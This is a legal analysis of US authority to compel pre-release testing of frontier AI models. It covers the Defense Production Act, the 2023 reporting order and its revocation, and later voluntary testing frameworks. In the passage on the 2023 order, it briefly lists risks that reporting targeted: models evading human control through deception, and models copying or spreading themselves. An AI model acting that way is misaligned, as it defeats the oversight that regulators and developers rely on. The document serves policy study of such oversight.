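# Legal bases for compelling pre-release AI testing in the United States

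## What would it mean to compel pre-release testing, and what does the law require now?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually test them before release. This testing includes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get a model to behave harmfully or show dangerous capabilities, such as giving instructions for making a pathogen or a working method of breaking into a computer network. In the United States, developers largely decide which tests to run and when to release a model. Federal testers have also examined dozens of models, by agreement with the companies. The legal question is how much of this testing the government could require if a company refused.

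### Four different demands

"Mandatory testing" is a loose phrase. It can refer to any of four legal duties.

| Demand | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled reporting | Tell the government about a model and the results of tests already run | A company sends the Commerce Department its red-teaming results for a new model |
| Compelled testing | Run tests that the government specifies | A company must measure whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent, even if it had no plan to |
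| Compelled access | Let government testers use or inspect the model | Federal evaluators receive a version with the safeguards switched off |
| Release hold | Keep the model off the market until a review ends, a period expires or permission comes | A company must wait 30 days after handing over the model |

A law that supports one of these demands may not support another, because each requires something different from the company. A reporting requirement covers information the company already has, and Congress has given many agencies the power to collect records. Reading that power to include ordering new experiments is a further step. A demand for access reaches the company's property, in some versions including the model weights (the learned numbers that, with the architecture, make up the working model), which raises a Fourth Amendment question about searches. A release hold stops the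 company from distributing a product, which raises a First Amendment question if the product counts as speech.

Federal law already compels pre-release testing of drugs. A drug company must run trials, submit the results, admit inspectors and wait for the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it sells a new drug. Congress wrote the inspection power and the approval requirement as separate provisions; the agency did not derive one from the other. Some AI products, such as diagnostic software, fall under the agency's rules for medical devices, but no comparable federal statute covers general-purpose models.

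### Where federal power over a company comes from

The federal government normally needs a statute to give a private company orders. Congress can impose a duty directly, or it can delegate power to an agency by authorizing it to write rules and issue orders within statutory limits. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can use these delegated powers or the few powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, but it cannot create new ones. It is also easy to revoke. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on a 1950 statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA), for its reporting duty, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

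Even a clear statute answers only half of the question. Congress can authorize an inspection that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

The leading case on presidents who act without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government's lawyers admitted that it had not met them. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

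Later courts have leaned more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which sorts presidential action by its relation to what Congress has done:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. His power is then at its greatest, because it includes his own and whatever Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the limits are uncertain.
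3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already set other procedures for taking over property. An order that makes AI developers file reports under a statute about such reports has Congress behind it. An order that bars a release without any statute would have to rest on the president's own powers over defense and foreign affairs, and Truman lost with a similar argument in wartime. It is harder to say whether such an order would also conflict with the will of Congress. Congress has not enacted a licensing scheme for AI, but courts have read congressional inaction as a refusal of power in some cases and, in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), as acceptance of a long-standing presidential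 practice.

Most real disputes would be over whether an existing statute can be read broadly enough to require testing. The Supreme Court has weakened the government's position in such disputes in two ways.

The major questions doctrine applies when an agency or president claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The government must then point to clear authorization from Congress, not a broad or vague phrase. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's reliance on a seldom-used Clean Air Act provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress often chooses broad words on purpose so that agencies can deal with unforeseen problems. That disagreement matters for AI because almost every federal statute in question predates frontier models. How the doctrine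 applies to presidents is less settled than how it applies to agencies. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not authorize tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) applies to any power an agency claims, large or small. It ended the forty-year practice, under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion. In that case, Congress had let fishery regulators place observers on private boats, and herring companies disputed whether the regulators could also make them pay the observers' wages. The Court sent that question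 back to the lower courts. An AI developer could likewise accept that a statute lets inspectors in but deny that it requires the company to build or pay for their tests.

Under these rules, the more the government demands, the clearer its statutory authority may need to be. A court might find authority for a modest demand, such as requiring a few companies to file reports, in general language about information. A power to hold back the main product of some of the country's largest companies is much more likely to need a statute that clearly grants it.

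### Executive Order 14409

No general federal law now requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it before release, give government testers access or wait for permission. Current federal policy relies on developers' consent.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final version reduced this to 30 days. Trump was due to sign on May 21 but postponed it that day because he disliked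 parts of the order and did not want to weaken the US position against China, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

Section 3 of the order requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model." Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and runs until the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." News reports, including Prairie Public's, describe this as 30 days before public release, but the access would start earlier if those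 partners get the model well before the public.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The policy is firm, but its legal effect is narrow. The clause governs only how section 3 is read, and section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already hold by law. It also covers only forms of prior permission and does not mention a duty to report. A company could not enforce it in court, because the order creates no rights against the government, and a later order could remove it. In the same month, the government sent Anthropic a directive that relied on export controls, which are outside the framework. Prairie Public's report concludes that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That is probably right for a general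 licensing system, but it is too broad a claim about every government demand, because existing statutes already delegate some power over companies.

White House officials presented the finished framework to leading developers in early August and do not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from press accounts such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear not to be covered. Developers are to submit models close to launch, and the models are then kept for up to 30 days in high-security environments that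 limit access by the company's own employees. A company that accepts these terms therefore agrees both to give early access and to something close to a temporary hold on its own internal use of the model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the result was a "de facto licensing regime." The phrase overstates the legal obligation, since a developer that declines breaks no rule in the order, but it is more plausible as a description of the pressure on developers. In late June the White House was publicly urging Meta to join the other large developers in submitting models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Secrecy makes the pressure difficult to judge from outside. A September 9 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter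 re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### CAISI's testing agreements

Under an older voluntary arrangement, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with developers. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

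The agreements allow testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. This access is considerable, but it depends on the developers' consent, and the announcement does not describe any power to demand a model from a company that does not participate.

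CAISI is also small and unsettled. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had asked the staff to report to it informally. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Even if a statute compelled access, the government would still need testers able to use that access, and Congress would have to fund them.

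### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company commits to internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work.

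None of this gives the government a right to see a model or delay it. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the companies keep control over who examines them and how. CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) quotes Trump calling the commitments "morally binding." They may still have an indirect legal effect. *What's In A Name* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, observes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter if someone harmed by a model sued its developer for negligence, but a court would rule only after the harm, so a lawsuit would not replace testing beforehand.

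Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day. It directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and starts work on a proposed statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. Arnold & Porter found nothing in the order that obligates private parties.

Federal activity has stayed voluntary since then, and by early December no order or enacted statute requiring pre-release testing appears to have followed. On December 3, administration officials met the accord's signatories and settled some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists December 31, 2026, for hiring an external auditor and January 31, 2027, as the companies' aim for a first board-committee review of compliance. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as reproduced in The Western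 Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills on federal oversight of frontier models, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act.

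## What did the 2023 executive order require, and what ended with its revocation?

Section 4.2 of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies under the Defense Production Act (DPA) within 90 days of October 30, 2023. Lawyers disagreed about whether the DPA allowed this. The order's wording leaves little doubt that the government wanted information. Section 4.2 did not tell developers to run tests, to give officials access to models or to delay a release.

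### Who had to report, and on what

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), was trained on broad data (generally without human-added labels), and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability to help build a weapon met the definition even if safeguards made the public version refuse to do so.

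Companies had to report on three subjects:

- **Training.** Current and planned work to train or produce these models, including how the company protected the training process against sophisticated threats.
- **Model weights.** Who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.
- **Red-teaming.** How the model performed in relevant tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

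NIST had 270 days to write its guidance. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Section 4.2 also covered large computing clusters, the groups of linked machines that companies use to train models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models.

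Two further provisions dealt with foreign customers of US cloud companies. They relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president restrict transactions involving a foreign interest during a declared emergency. The order told the secretary to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could aid malicious cyber activity. The regulations would also require cloud companies to ensure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities. Neither requirement would bind cloud companies until Commerce made the rules final.

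### Reporting without a duty to test

The red-teaming clause came closest to compelling tests. Before NIST issued its guidance, the clause required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted." A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to report, and section 4.2 did not require it to run the tests.

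Even once the guidance existed, the order probably did not require developers to test their models. A government lawyer might have argued that a duty to report results based on the guidance implied a duty to test in line with it, but other parts of the order count against that reading. Section 4.1 told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-teaming. Section 4.4 asked the secretary of homeland security to recommend ways of regulating models that raise chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, including requirements for safety evaluations. The administration would have had little reason to ask for recommendations about a requirement it had just imposed. Reporting could still have encouraged testing, since few companies would want to tell the government that they had not checked whether their model could help someone make a weapon.

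The clause on model weights likewise required a company to report who held the weights and how it protected them, but not to hand them over or let a federal tester use the model.

Section 4.2 also did not make a model's release conditional on a waiting period, a minimum test score, or an official's permission. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis," with no deadline tied to a launch date. Under this section, a developer could have reported alarming test results and released the model the same day.

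### The thresholds and a worked example

A company cannot know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore used computing power to decide, for the time being, who had to report. These interim thresholds applied until Commerce set its own:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
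- any computing cluster in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

Developers can estimate in advance whether a language model will cross the first line. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. Running the model on the token accounts for about two of the six, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for the other four. This gives a standard approximation:

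training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13), the calculation is:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This total is 20 percent above the threshold, so the developer would have had to report. If the developer trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part, so a very large model can still fall below the threshold.

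A cluster running constantly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would finish the example training run in 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days. Real training runs take longer because clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum speed.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was a thousand times lower than the general one, and a model could cross it without meeting the order's definition, which required "tens of billions" of parameters. By the same formula, a model with 7 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens. The interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that the developer had to report anyway, but the order did not resolve the conflict.

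### The January 2024 survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and surveys of the defense industrial base, was responsible for collecting the reports. BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, according to a notice it later published in the Federal Register (2024). The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On January 29, the White House announced that it had used the DPA to compel these reports.

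BIS already surveyed critical industries under the DPA, usually on topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research, and it sent this survey without waiting for a new regulation. By September 2024, Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 2023 order therefore did lead to compelled reporting. But one survey did not provide the continuing reports the order called for, so BIS turned to rulemaking to get them.

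### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024, and took comments until October 11. The rule would have added a standing duty to the bureau's regulations on industrial-base surveys. It covered US citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The process in the Federal Register notice had four steps:

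1. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer all of them.
3. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to submit a new one. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, with the option of asking for more time.
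4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The questions had to address the order's three subjects. BIS added a fourth, "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models or about national security risks, and said its questions might not be limited to these four. BIS cited section 4.2(a)(i) of the order for the fourth subject, but that provision lists only three. The rule would thus have let BIS ask about more than the order directed.

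BIS also changed some of the thresholds:

| | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster connections | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such limit |
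| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |

The new cluster test required faster connections than the old one but could now cover machines spread over several sites. Under the proposal, companies would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the estimate above does. The proposal's definition of training included later stages, such as fine-tuning a finished model with human feedback, but it did not specify whether companies had to add those stages together when calculating the size of a "training run."

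BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the rule's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. It asked for public comment in particular on whether quarterly notice was the right frequency, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and where the thresholds should be.

Like the order, the proposed rule did not require companies to delay a release, and its timetable did not guarantee that BIS would see test results before a launch. For example, a company planning to start a large training run in May would notify BIS by April 15 and answer questions about a model that did not yet exist. If it finished training in August, tested the model in September and released it on October 1, its next notice would be due on October 15. BIS would then send its questions, and the answers could arrive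 in mid-November, six weeks after the release.

The proposal also did not expressly require any test, but BIS's power to reject incomplete answers might have made testing necessary in practice. If BIS asked how a model performed at a dangerous task and the company replied that it had not checked, officials would have had to decide whether that answer was complete. The proposed rule gave no standard for that decision, and BIS never had to apply the rule.

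### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) among 78 revoked Biden-era orders and memoranda. Its opening statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but does not mention AI or address whether the DPA had supported the reporting duty.

The revocation ended the president's instruction to the secretary of commerce but did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under it. Section 3(b) of the revoking order required two White House officials to review all actions under the revoked orders and take steps to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate, which would have made little sense if the actions had already lapsed. Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, required a separate review of actions under the AI order.

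The underlying powers also survived. Section 4(a) of the revoking order preserved the authority that agencies hold by law. Commerce had received its DPA powers from Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which is not on the list of 78 revoked actions. If the DPA authorizes surveys of AI developers, the revocation did not stop BIS from sending another.

The revocation ended the order's instruction on cloud services. In a letter to Congress on March 17, 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), President Trump reported the revocation and noted that the national emergency underlying the cloud provisions, which President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, remained in effect. A president could use that emergency again as a basis for rules on cloud providers' foreign customers.

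### What happened to the rule and the survey

A proposed rule is not binding, so the BIS proposal had created no duty for the revocation to end. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed it at the final-rule stage months after the revocation. The entry was probably left over from earlier agendas and not a sign that the administration meant to adopt the rule, since the article marks new items with an asterisk and the AI reporting rule has none.

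The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report* on actions completed in fiscal year 2025 does not list the rule among Commerce's entries. That is only weak evidence that the rule was still pending, because the report may not count proposals that were quietly abandoned. Even if it was pending, BIS could not finalize the old text without a new justification, because the proposal cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority and took most of its questions from it.

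The status of the survey is less clear, because neither the revoking order nor the letter to Congress mentions it. Companies that had answered in full had already met the demand, and after January 20 no presidential order required BIS to keep asking for updates. A company that had not finished answering could have argued that the survey no longer had a purpose, and BIS could have replied that its power to demand answers came from the DPA. No such dispute has become public. The government may now get some of the same information through the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, because participating companies may face probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

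The public record does not establish which companies received the survey, which answered in full, whether any refused, or what officials did with the answers. Much of this is due to confidentiality. BIS noted in the Federal Register that the DPA bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

It is also unclear how much the first reports said about testing. In September 2024, eight months after the survey went out, BIS wrote that the order's minimum threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." It estimated that zero to 15 companies had crossed the reporting thresholds, so possibly none had. The first answers may therefore have dealt mostly with plans and security measures, with few red-team results from models above the threshold. No court appears to have ruled on the reporting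 duty, including whether a company could refuse to answer, before President Trump revoked the order.

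## Did the Defense Production Act authorize the 2023 reporting duty?

President Biden's order cited the DPA but did not name the provision behind the reporting duty. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that it was probably section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), because the order's demand for "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording. Commerce also described its demand as a survey, and section 705 is usually used for surveys. The section gives the president broad power to collect information. The dispute is mainly about whether the safety of AI models is related closely enough to national defense, and whether a survey power can support a reporting duty with no end date.

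### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He may require reports and recordkeeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" for defense purposes.

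Congress also limited the power by requiring officials, before an inquiry begins, to define its "scope and purpose" and make sure that no "adequate and authoritative data" already exist at a federal or other responsible agency. A developer that has let CAISI test its models might now argue that Commerce already has the results. That argument would not excuse the developer from answering questions that CAISI never asked, such as who can copy the model weights.

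Anyone who willfully refuses a demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a large AI developer, but the prison term might worry its executives. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

The Act's definition of "national defense," reproduced in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, covers "programs for military and energy production or construction," help for foreign nations with their military or critical infrastructure, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity." It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration." Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based," whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security,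 including economic security and public health or safety.

In 1950 this definition covered only military and atomic energy operations, as Mehra (2025) recounts in *Executive Orders on AI*. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Ordinary industrial-base surveys

BIS normally uses section 705 to find out whether American companies can supply what the military and other essential users need. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to identify the qualification rules, costs and delays that hold back the use of 3D printing in defense production. Newsroom America files the announcement under the Defense Production Act, and section 705 is probably the legal basis, as it is for most BIS surveys of this kind.

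Some surveys also cover security. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport aircraft. The study includes more than ten pages on what manufacturers paid for physical and cyber protection. BIS had also studied the American AI sector in 1994.

The 2023 duty had much in common with this work. It required companies in an industry that matters to defense to report on their plans, equipment and security. Unlike the 3D printing survey, it also covered how dangerous a company's product might be to the public. Companies had to keep reporting "on an ongoing basis," while past surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time.

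### The case for the duty

The government never had to defend the duty in court. Its argument would probably have had four steps:

1. Section 705 reaches any person and leaves it to the president to judge what information is necessary or appropriate. Nothing in its text exempts software companies or test results.
2. National defense includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order covered models that could pose serious risks in these areas.
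3. Officials cannot assess what the AI industry could contribute to defense unless they know whether its models are reliable and secure. The order itself gave this reason, describing its aim as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI."
4. The duty was only to provide information. A company that filed its report could go on training and releasing models.

The link to national defense needs the most support. Morrison Foerster's 2023 client alert identified emergency preparedness as one possible link but did not decide whether the disclosures fell within the DPA. Under the disaster-relief statute that the DPA refers to, preparedness includes steps to reduce the effects of a "hazard" on civilians. Mehra reads man-made hazards to include terrorism and sabotage. A report on whether a model helps novices make a pathogen could plausibly help officials prepare for an attack.

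Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, were more favorable to the government. They considered the main public arguments against the duty "legally dubious." But they found this use of section 705 unusual for peacetime and thought it might be executive overreach. They did not think existing statutes could support a full licensing system for frontier models.

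### Objections and replies

Some opponents argued that Congress wrote the DPA to increase production, not to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues replied that safety testing is as much a part of making a complex product as machining its parts, and that the Act's stated purpose is the security of the United States. A simpler reply is that a reporting duty does not restrict production, so the objection would be stronger against an order that stopped a company from releasing a model.

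Section 705 does not require a national emergency, though others objected that AI was not one. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he complained that peacetime surveys of American companies would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of their owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, and Congress weakened its force in 2003 by adding the sentence on industry studies without limiting it to wartime.

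Mehra's paper, published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, contains the most detailed case against the duty. She accepts that the broad wording of section 705, read alone, could plausibly support disclosure requirements. But the section allows such requirements only for the "enforcement or administration" of the Act, and she reads the Act as a tool for securing critical goods and services against immediate or foreseeable threats. In her view, the order dealt instead with speculative dangers and general social harms, such as bias, fraud and job losses.

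The passages Mehra quotes on those harms come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2, which created the reporting duty, was much narrower and dealt with dangerous capabilities and security. A court would have had good reason to judge the duty by that section rather than by the rest of the order.

Mehra also argues that the DPA deals with shortages and other tangible needs, while AI is a fast-growing technology with no shortage to relieve. She notes that the AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. But the Act's definition of critical infrastructure expressly includes cyber-based systems, and section 705 does not require a shortage before BIS studies an industry. A survey can be most useful while there is still time to prevent a shortage.

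Her history of the Act, from Korean War contracts and the Trans-Alaska Pipeline to ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, supports her view of the statute as a whole. But most of these examples involve the president's powers to put government orders first or pay for production, not the power to collect information. Earlier BIS surveys are a better comparison, and questions about computing clusters and the security of model weights look fairly ordinary beside them.

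Mehra would also require a clear connection, or "nexus," between the reports and the Act's purposes. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. The court based its decision on the order's conflict with federal labor law, so the case is limited support for a nexus test. A court reviewing the AI reporting duty would still have looked for some connection, since section 705 requires the information to serve the Act.

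Mehra thinks courts would probably accept a narrower order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggests requiring developers to "evaluate and train" models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure, which would demand more of companies than the 2023 order did. She therefore disagrees with the Biden administration partly about the reasons for imposing requirements, not only about how demanding they are.

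The taxpayer advocacy group National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*, questioned whether AI was vital to national defense. It argued that nobody knew whether even the most advanced models could help with biological warfare or hacking. The capabilities of Mythos Preview have since undercut the argument about hacking. Uncertainty is also a weak reason to forbid an inquiry, because Congress meant section 705 for cases where the government lacks good data.

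The group also warned of a "backdoor licensing regime." The phrase overstates a duty to report, but it makes more sense as a warning about what might follow. An agency that regularly receives test results can more easily press a company to delay a launch or later justify binding rules.

### A survey or a form of regulation?

The government would have had more trouble answering the objection that a permanent duty to report safety tests is regulation, whatever officials call it. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the demand "a survey," but she also said that companies would have to share information every time they trained a new large language model. An ordinary survey ends when BIS has enough answers to write its assessment. Mehra argues that the AI reports seemed designed to inform future regulation, not to support the production or protection of anything needed for defense.

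Parts of section 705 support the government's position. The section allows the president to collect information by regulation and to require record-keeping, a duty that normally continues over time. Its text does not limit the president to one questionnaire per industry.

Section 705's history makes this answer less convincing. The original DPA also let the president control prices and wages, and section 705 helped officials run those controls. Until 1992, the section contained a paragraph on information that the Office of Price Stabilization had collected under it. But Congress let the price and wage powers expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, and none of the remaining titles sets up a program to regulate product safety. Critics can therefore argue that section 705 only helps officials carry out the Act's other programs and cannot serve as a regulatory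 program of its own.

The 2003 sentence is the best reply, because it makes studying the industrial base a sufficient reason to collect information. But it covers studies of the industry's "capabilities" to support national defense. Questions about computing power or stolen weights fit easily. The results of a biological weapons test fit less well, because they mainly concern what someone could do with a model against the public. To justify asking for those results, the government would have to rely more on homeland security or emergency preparedness, and explain which of its tasks under the DPA the results would help it perform.

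A court would probably have upheld a single survey about computing power, security measures and tests that companies had already run, but the permanent reporting duty was more vulnerable to challenge. The rule proposed in 2024 would have added to the risk, because its category of "other information" about safety and reliability was so open-ended that BIS might have struggled to show a defense purpose for every question.

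### The major questions doctrine

Mehra suggests that the duty's economic and political significance might also have led a court to apply the major questions doctrine. She expects that companies would have needed specialized staff and new compliance systems, and that complying could have delayed their products. As evidence of political significance, she notes that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024.

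The direct cost of reporting was probably too small to trigger the doctrine. Even at a generous $500 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated for its proposed rule would cost the whole industry $2.5 million. That is little for companies that can afford training runs above the threshold, and the order did not make them delay any product. The state bills show that regulating AI is politically important, but not that filing a report with BIS is.

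Courts may also consider how far the government's reading of a statute could reach. If national defense covers the safety of any product that could cause a disaster, BIS might demand permanent reports from chemical plants, drug companies and carmakers too. The government would need to explain where the power stops, perhaps by limiting its claim to products with serious military uses or to threats against critical infrastructure.

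The reporting duty's connection to national security might have helped the government. Mehra argues that the major questions doctrine is less of a threat to statutes that overlap with the president's own powers over foreign affairs. She cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the country without raising the doctrine. But the reporting duty applied to companies inside the United States, where the president's independent powers are weaker. A link to foreign affairs also may not be enough to avoid the doctrine, since three justices relied on it in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case.

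Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what "national defense" means. But section 705 expressly gives the president discretion over what information is necessary, and a court would have to respect that discretion within the limits of the Act. The major questions doctrine therefore does not greatly weaken the government's case for a reporting duty alone. It would be a much larger obstacle if officials used section 705 to order new safety tests, because the section does not mention testing and running the tests could cost far more than filing a report.

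### Why no court decided the question

Opponents raised these objections in public but do not appear to have taken them to court before the order was revoked. Utah and 19 other states questioned the order's legality in a comment to the government in February 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, who knew of no lawsuit as of that July.

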